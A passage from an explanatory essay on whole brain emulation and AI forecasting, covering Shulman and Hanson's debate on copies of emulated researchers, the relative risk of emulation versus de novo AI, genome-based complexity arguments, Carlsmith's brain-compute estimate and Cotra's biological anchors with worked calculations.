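Shulman was more worried, because a million copies of one person would start with the same aims, unlike a population of ordinary people. He imagined a government that secretly developed emulation, scanned a few loyal experts, and used huge numbers of copies to improve the technology and control its rivals. Hanson thought this was paranoid. He expected technical secrets to leak and companies to choose people for their skills, and he pointed out that even twins fight. Shulman argued that governments should agree on inspections before such a race began.

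Shulman also gave a simple model of how copies might speed up their own development. Let s be the knowledge gained so far, measured in researcher-years of work. Let h be the amount of hardware, and let e be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

because h × e researchers are at work, and e rises as they learn to run emulations more efficiently. Suppose, for example, that e = s/10,000. With 1,000 units of hardware, knowledge grows by a tenth of its current level each year and doubles about every seven years. With 10,000 units, it doubles about every eight months. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, each doubling takes longer than the last. Shulman concluded that steady growth would be a coincidence, and that a project could turn slow progress into an explosion by acquiring much more hardware.

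The 2026 figures suggest that the first emulations could not start such an explosion. At 20,000 chips each, a thousand emulated researchers would need 20 million chips, more than Epoch AI estimated were running worldwide at the end of 2025. A laboratory could hire a thousand human researchers for far less. Shulman's worry becomes serious only if emulations get much cheaper, or if nobody learns how to build them until chips are far more plentiful. Hanson similarly said in 2011 that emulation would be riskier if cheap computers arrived before good models of brain cells, because the first team to succeed could then make many copies at once.

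### One dangerous transition or two

Even if emulations are safe, they may only delay a more dangerous technology. According to Eth, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that de novo AI will eventually be more powerful than emulations because the brain's design doesn't limit it. People must survive the arrival of both technologies if emulations come first, but they face only one great risk if de novo AI does, since emulations would then add little to it.

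Eth replies that emulations could make the later transition much safer. Emulated researchers might be cleverer than any living person and could think much faster. They could also give a new AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose that going straight to de novo AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5 per cent risk. Emulation first is then safer only if the emulations reduce the later risk to below about 16 per cent. If they reduce it to 10 per cent, the total risk is

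1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 per cent

which is a clear improvement on 20. But trying to build emulations might produce neuromorphic AI instead. If that happened and carried a 40 per cent risk, a 22 per cent chance of its happening would be enough to cancel the whole benefit.

This is why Bostrom thought it might be better to promote AI built from scratch even if emulations were safer. Eth accepts the danger and supports speeding up work on emulation only if this speeds up neuromorphic AI less. The paper recommends tiny probes that could record activity inside living neurons, arguing that emulation can hardly succeed without them. But it also lists these probes among the technologies that would help neuromorphic AI, so Eth has to assume that they would help emulation more.

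Whether emulations would be wise guardians also depends on who makes them and why. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work and companies copy whichever ones earn the most. Eth reports that Hanson expects these workers to be smarter, more patient and more law-abiding than most people today, which would help with safety. But such an economy would be fiercely competitive, and companies racing to build AI from scratch might treat safeguards as optional. Emulations that altered themselves to work harder or make more copies could also crowd out those that kept their original values.

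The speed of emulations is also in doubt. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that they might typically think 1,000 times faster than people. The 2026 estimate is that emulations on today's chips could run at most about five times faster than life. The simulation has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and thousands of chips must exchange results before the next update. Running 1,000 times faster would leave a tenth of a microsecond for each update, but sending a message from one chip to another and back takes about a microsecond. Chips designed for the purpose might do better, though they would need to be very different from today's.

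### The recent case against relying on emulation

The 2026 estimate concludes that emulations are unlikely to make the arrival of very capable AI much safer, mainly because they will probably come too late. Once AI built from scratch can do most intellectual work, emulations would be useful only for tasks they do better than both people and AI. Living people can already supervise AI and explain their values to researchers, and they cost far less than emulations. The estimate also argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have spent much longer testing language models.

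Emulations could still matter if governments agreed to stop developing AI for a while and used the time to build them. But the author calculates that funding emulation research in advance would help only slightly. Let T be the number of months needed to build an emulation during such a pause, and let λ be the chance in each month that the pause collapses. If earlier research saves Δ months, the chance that this makes the difference between finishing in time and finishing too late is about

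λ × Δ × 2.718^(−λT)

This chance is small if the pause is very stable, because the builders would finish in time anyway, or very unstable, because they would fail anyway. It is greatest when λ = 1/T, reaching about 0.9 per cent if building takes 12 months and $100 million of earlier research saves 0.3 months. The author uses 0.3 per cent as a more typical figure, multiplies it by a 1 per cent chance that such a pause happens and emulations are useful in it, and assumes that success would then lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. On these assumptions, the $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million.

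Most of these inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure. Someone who put the chance of a long pause at 30 per cent, and thought emulations would be useful during it, would calculate a benefit 30 times larger. The conclusion also assumes that advanced AI arrives before emulations. If progress on AI built from scratch stopped for several decades, emulations could come first, and the older arguments about human motives and dangerous copies would become urgent again.

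## What does the difficulty of simulating biology imply for AI forecasts?

Scientists can barely simulate a bacterium, so it is tempting to conclude that human-like AI must be a very long way off. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Building human-like AI requires copying a human brain.
2. Copying a brain requires simulating its cells.
3. Nobody will be able to simulate a whole brain's cells for many decades.

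If all three premises are true, human-like AI is many decades away. But "simulating its cells" can mean either following the cells' chemistry or modelling how each neuron turns inputs into outputs. Under the first meaning, the third premise is very strong, since the job would take billions of times more chips than exist, but the second is doubtful. Under the second meaning, the second premise is nearly certain, but the third is weaker, because the main obstacle is missing measurements rather than computing power. A sceptic has to use the same meaning in both premises.

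The first premise matters most, because no finding about cells can support it. Suppose someone gives it a 10 per cent chance, and gives the other two 60 and 90 per cent if the first is true. The chance that all three hold is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 5 per cent. Human-like AI might still be far off for other reasons, but this argument would give little reason to think so.

Someone could arrive at the first premise by combining Hanson's view that emulation was the easier route with Lee's view that emulation wouldn't work. That position was respectable in 2011, when AI written by hand had disappointed people for decades, but it is much harder to defend now that networks trained from scratch write software and solve olympiad problems. A sceptic can make a weaker claim, that AI will stall until engineers borrow some feature of the brain they have missed. This may be true, but testing it means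 looking at what AI systems fail to do.

### What Lee expected

Lee told a commenter that he hadn't denied that people might someday build devices with human-like intelligence. He thought they were unlikely to do it by "porting" a brain, and he called the prospects of other strategies "orthogonal to this debate". He expected brain-inspired software to reach human-like intelligence instead, but gave no date.

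Other sceptics doubt that AI is near without relying on the first premise. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, predicted that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049. He argued that there are several kinds of human intelligence, and that human intelligence depends on having a body and takes years of upbringing to develop. He also compared computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which is useless without a design and skilled builders. The difficulty of simulating cells is irrelevant to these objections, which are about AI built from scratch and can be confirmed or refuted by progress in AI.

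### Does the genome limit how complicated the brain is?

Yudkowsky's argument from the size of human DNA resembles one that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had made in 2010. Kurzweil was responding to people who thought software as capable as a brain would need trillions of lines of code. The human genome has three billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record, or about 800 million bytes in total by his rounding. Much of the genome is repetitive, so he estimated that it could be compressed to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain, which comes to a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line.

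The biologist PZ Myers replied that the brain's design is not in the genome. Genes specify which proteins cells make and when, and a brain forms as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long. Biologists learned what it does by experimenting on the proteins it interacts with, and could not have inferred its function from its sequence.

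Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed building a brain by decoding DNA and had used the genome only to estimate complexity. He also said he expected scientists to understand the brain's basic principles in two decades, not one as the press had reported. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, rejected the genome estimate too, arguing that counting the transistors in an Intel processor can't show that Microsoft Word is simple.

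The dispute is easier to judge with the sources of information listed separately:

information in a brain ≤ genome + rest of the egg cell + laws of chemistry + chance + experience

Kurzweil counted only the information in the genome. Myers was wrong if he meant that a small seed, such as a genome, can never limit the complexity of what grows from it. If a process receives nothing from outside, the seed and the rules together fully describe the result, however complicated it looks. But a brain receives a great deal from outside, just as a processor receives software that its designers never wrote.

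Kurzweil tried to allow for this by limiting his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella objected, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs light to organise itself properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella thought Myers was too harsh but mostly right.

Kurzweil had already conceded much of this. In an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome holds. He explained the difference by saying that genes specify self-organising processes that start from partly random wiring. This randomness helps his case if the aim is to build a generic brain, because a programmer can replace one set of random details with another, but not if the aim is to copy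 a particular person.

Later research supports part of each position. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) agree with Myers that the genome is not a blueprint, because no part of it corresponds to a particular part of the body. They compare it to the compressed layer in the middle of an autoencoder, a type of neural network. Such a network compresses pictures of horses, for example, into a short list of numbers, which its second half decodes to produce new pictures. On this view, the embryo's cells do the decoding, but unlike an artificial network, they also have to build the decoding machinery as they go.

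The genome is useless without its decoder, which supports Myers, but a short code may still be enough to produce a brain, as Kurzweil thought. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea on artificial networks. They trained a network with about 2,000 parameters to generate the connections of a larger one, which had about 600,000 and recognised handwritten digits. The generated network got 94 per cent of digits right before any training of its own, against about 98 per cent for a fully trained one. Shuffling the generated connections cut the score to 10 per cent, the level expected by chance.

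This is about a 300-fold compression, whereas the human cortex would need about a million-fold. The compressed rules were also specialised. A network that started from them learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections.

Even if Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes were exactly right, it would not help anyone find the program. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of that length. Evolution produced one that works through an enormous number of trials on living animals, so even a short program can take a very long time to discover. Forecasters therefore can't use the size of the genome to predict when AI will arrive, though they can fairly cite it against the claim that people would have to write out all of the brain's complexity by hand.

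Novella also questioned Kurzweil's belief in exponential progress. He argued that genome sequencing had sped up because the last tenth was no harder than the first, whereas in other fields each improvement is harder than the one before. His example was speech recognition, which had stopped improving much by 2010. It has since become very good because engineers trained large neural networks on recordings, which they could do without having finished reverse-engineering the brain's language areas.

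### The brain as a measure of computing power

Forecasters can also use the brain without copying it, by estimating how much computing power it has and when computers will have as much. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He measured computing power in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication.

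His preferred method counts what the brain's parts do. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If a computer needs between one and 100 operations to handle each spike, the total lies between

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 2 × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

which is close to the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith found plausible. A second method scales up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as part of the visual system.

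A third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith estimated a chance of under 10 per cent that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software.

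A single Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, whereas the 2026 estimate for running an emulation was 20,000 such chips. Part of the difference comes from memory, which Carlsmith set aside. He also considered an easier task, because a program can match what a brain does without storing every synapse. He warned that his figures do not imply that such AI is near, because someone still has to create the software, and training a network takes far more computing than running it. A typical image-recognition network of the time needed a billion times more operations to train than to classify one picture.

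### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) how many operations it would take to train "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020. "Transformative" here means that the AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, the approach treats computing power as the main bottleneck and uses it to estimate when such AI might arrive.

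Cotra's formula is roughly

training operations = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per second. D is the number of examples it must learn from, which grows with the number of parameters. H is the horizon, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well on one example. The horizon is about a second for guessing the next word and could be years for learning a profession.

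Her "genome anchor" shows how this works. It assumes that F is 10¹⁶, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs may be less efficient. The model has one parameter for each of the genome's 750 million bytes and needs about one example per parameter. Each example lasts about five years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, because evolution judges an animal over much of its life. The total is

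10¹⁶ × (1.6 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 10³³ operations

Cotra's median was 3 × 10³³, because she used a range for each quantity rather than a single value. She doubted this anchor, since nobody in 2020 knew how to design a network that did so much with so few parameters.

The table compares her anchors with the computation used to train Grok 4, a model the company xAI released in 2025. Outside estimates put this at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

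| Anchor | Cotra's median, in operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁷ | 2 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 200 billion |
| What all animals' brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |

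Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

In this approach, the forecast changes only to a limited extent if brains are harder to model than expected. Training runs grew 4.4-fold a year between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Grok 4 in 2025, which took 5 × 10²⁶. If Carlsmith's estimate for the brain were a thousand times too low, the genome anchor would rise a thousandfold, and training runs growing at that pace would reach it less than five years later than otherwise. The delay would be longer for the anchors based on brain-sized networks, because larger networks also need more examples. Slower growth in training runs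 would lengthen it further.

### Do the anchors constrain how people build AI?

Yudkowsky attacked this way of forecasting AI in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use resources so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A better technique could cut the computing required by a huge factor, or researchers could have enough computing and still lack a technique that worked.

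The anchors give some support to this criticism, since the highest is 100 trillion times the lowest. Estimates based on the same process can also disagree. Winfield calculated the energy needed to evolve human-level AI in a computer by multiplying the number of generations, the population size, and the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He guessed that each test of a creature with a human-sized brain would take 10¹⁷ joules, and multiplied this by a million to cover generations, population size and failed attempts. The total is about 200 years of the world's energy use. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations, run on H100s at full power, would take more than 100 million years' worth.

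Alexander gives another reason to be suspicious of the forecast in *Bio Anchors*. People have joked since the last century that forecasters always expect AI in about 30 years, a pattern known as Platt's Law. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Alexander wondered whether she and the many experts who gave similar dates had unconsciously adjusted their assumptions to get a respectable answer.

Defenders replied that Cotra had not claimed that AI must work like a brain. She spread her probabilities over several anchors, kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were too low, and assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the requirement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, argued that the anchors were more useful as a rough limit on how late AI might come than as a precise date. That is a better use for them, but even the evolution anchor is not a firm ceiling,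 because it counts the computing done inside animals' brains and leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world they lived in.

Six years later, Cotra's account of how AI would develop looks more accurate than the date she forecast. In 2020 she described how a company might automate customer service by training a network on internet text, fine-tuning it on examples of good replies, and then improving it using people's ratings. Companies soon used much the same method to build chatbots. She also considered that training on very short horizons, such as predicting the next word, might teach most of the skills needed for longer tasks. This now looks closer to the truth than her anchors with horizons of months or years.

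Cotra's forecast date depended heavily on how fast algorithms improve. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed to train a short-horizon network about every three years, reducing it from 10³¹ operations to about 3 × 10³⁰ by 2025. Some later estimates for language models suggest that the requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen to about 6 × 10²⁸ operations by 2025, which is roughly 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, instead of 6,000 times. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast to around 2040.

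The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Her forecast date is still 26 years away, so slower progress could yet prove that judgement wrong. But Yudkowsky, who had expected AI sooner than Cotra did, was right that her date was more likely to be too late than too early. He was less right that biological comparisons are useless, because her focus on computing power led her to expect much of what followed.

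### What emulation adds to a forecast

The idea of brain emulation supports the claim that human-level AI is possible. Brains are physical, and a computer can in principle imitate a physical process as closely as anyone likes. A computer could therefore do what a brain does, even if simulating every atom would be far too slow to be practical. A few people, including the physicist Roger Penrose, reject this argument because they think the brain relies on physics that no computer can calculate. If the argument is sound, human-level AI is possible in principle, but forecasters can't use the argument to estimate when it will arrive.

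Emulation is also a second route to human-level AI if building it from scratch fails. A commenter on Lee's blog, fastpathguru, understood Hanson to be using emulation as a worst case that limits how hard the problem can be. Lee answered that the limit was not very strict, since people might never have the knowledge or the computing power to copy a brain. Both points are fair, because emulation could serve as a fallback, but only once it works.

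How much it helps depends on the other route. Suppose emulation is impossible for the next 30 years and then takes another 40 years on average, which is close to Schons's more cautious dates. Suppose also that AI built from scratch has the same chance of reaching human level in every year, and that the average wait for it is 10 years. There is then only a 5 per cent chance of still waiting after 30 years. In those cases the possibility of emulation cuts the remaining wait from 10 years to 8, because the yearly rates add up:

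1 / (1/10 + 1/40) = 8 years

Emulation therefore shortens the expected wait by 5 per cent of two years, or about five weeks, so proof that brain emulation is impossible would push the forecast date back by only that much.

Suppose that AI built from scratch has stalled, and that the average wait for it is 200 years. There is an 86 per cent chance that it will not have arrived after 30 years, and emulation then cuts the average remaining wait from 200 years to 33.

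| AI built from scratch | Expected wait without emulation | Expected wait with emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 years | 9.9 years |
| Stalled | 200 years | 57 years |
| Equal chance of either | 105 years | 33 years |

In the last row, emulation cuts the average wait by more than two thirds but leaves the median at about 22 years, because half of the probability falls before emulation could arrive. The difficulty of copying brains therefore has little effect on a median forecast and matters mainly for estimating the risk of a long stall.

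The example treats the two routes as independent, which they probably aren't. Capable AI would speed up neuron tracing and other emulation work, so emulation might come soonest when it was least needed as a fallback. If AI built from scratch stalled because its methods had reached their limits, emulation research could continue. But a long chip shortage would slow both routes, and the fallback would help less than the table suggests.
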